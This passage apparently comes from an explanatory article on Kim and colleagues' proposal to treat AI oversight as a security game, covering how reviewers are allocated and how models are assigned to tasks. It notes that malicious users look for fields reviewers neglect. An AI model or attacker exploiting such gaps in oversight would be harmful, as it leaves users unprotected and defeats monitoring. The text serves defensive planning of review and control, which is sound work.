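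The choice of attacker matters too. A malicious user may look for fields that reviewers have neglected, such as medicine when they are busy with coding, so the organization gains from anticipating the user's response. Ordinary faults don't shift according to where reviewers work, so if the organization has good estimates of how often they occur, it can send reviewers where they will prevent the most harm on average.

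### Assigning models to tasks

The third proposal concerns providers that run several models with different costs and abilities. A provider can't use its most reliable model for everything, so it must decide which tasks need it most. Giving a task to a better model corresponds to covering a target with a patrol, except that even the best model sometimes fails. Kim and colleagues expect failures to concentrate where protection is weakest.

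The provider would have to make these assignments in real time, often without knowing how reliable each model is at a given task. It would have to learn this during use, while attackers were also learning. Unlike an airport's fixed list of terminals, the tasks people give to language models are open-ended. Some failures also appear only when several models interact. Kim and colleagues suggest that games with several stages may be necessary, because the payoffs could change too quickly for a plan computed once.
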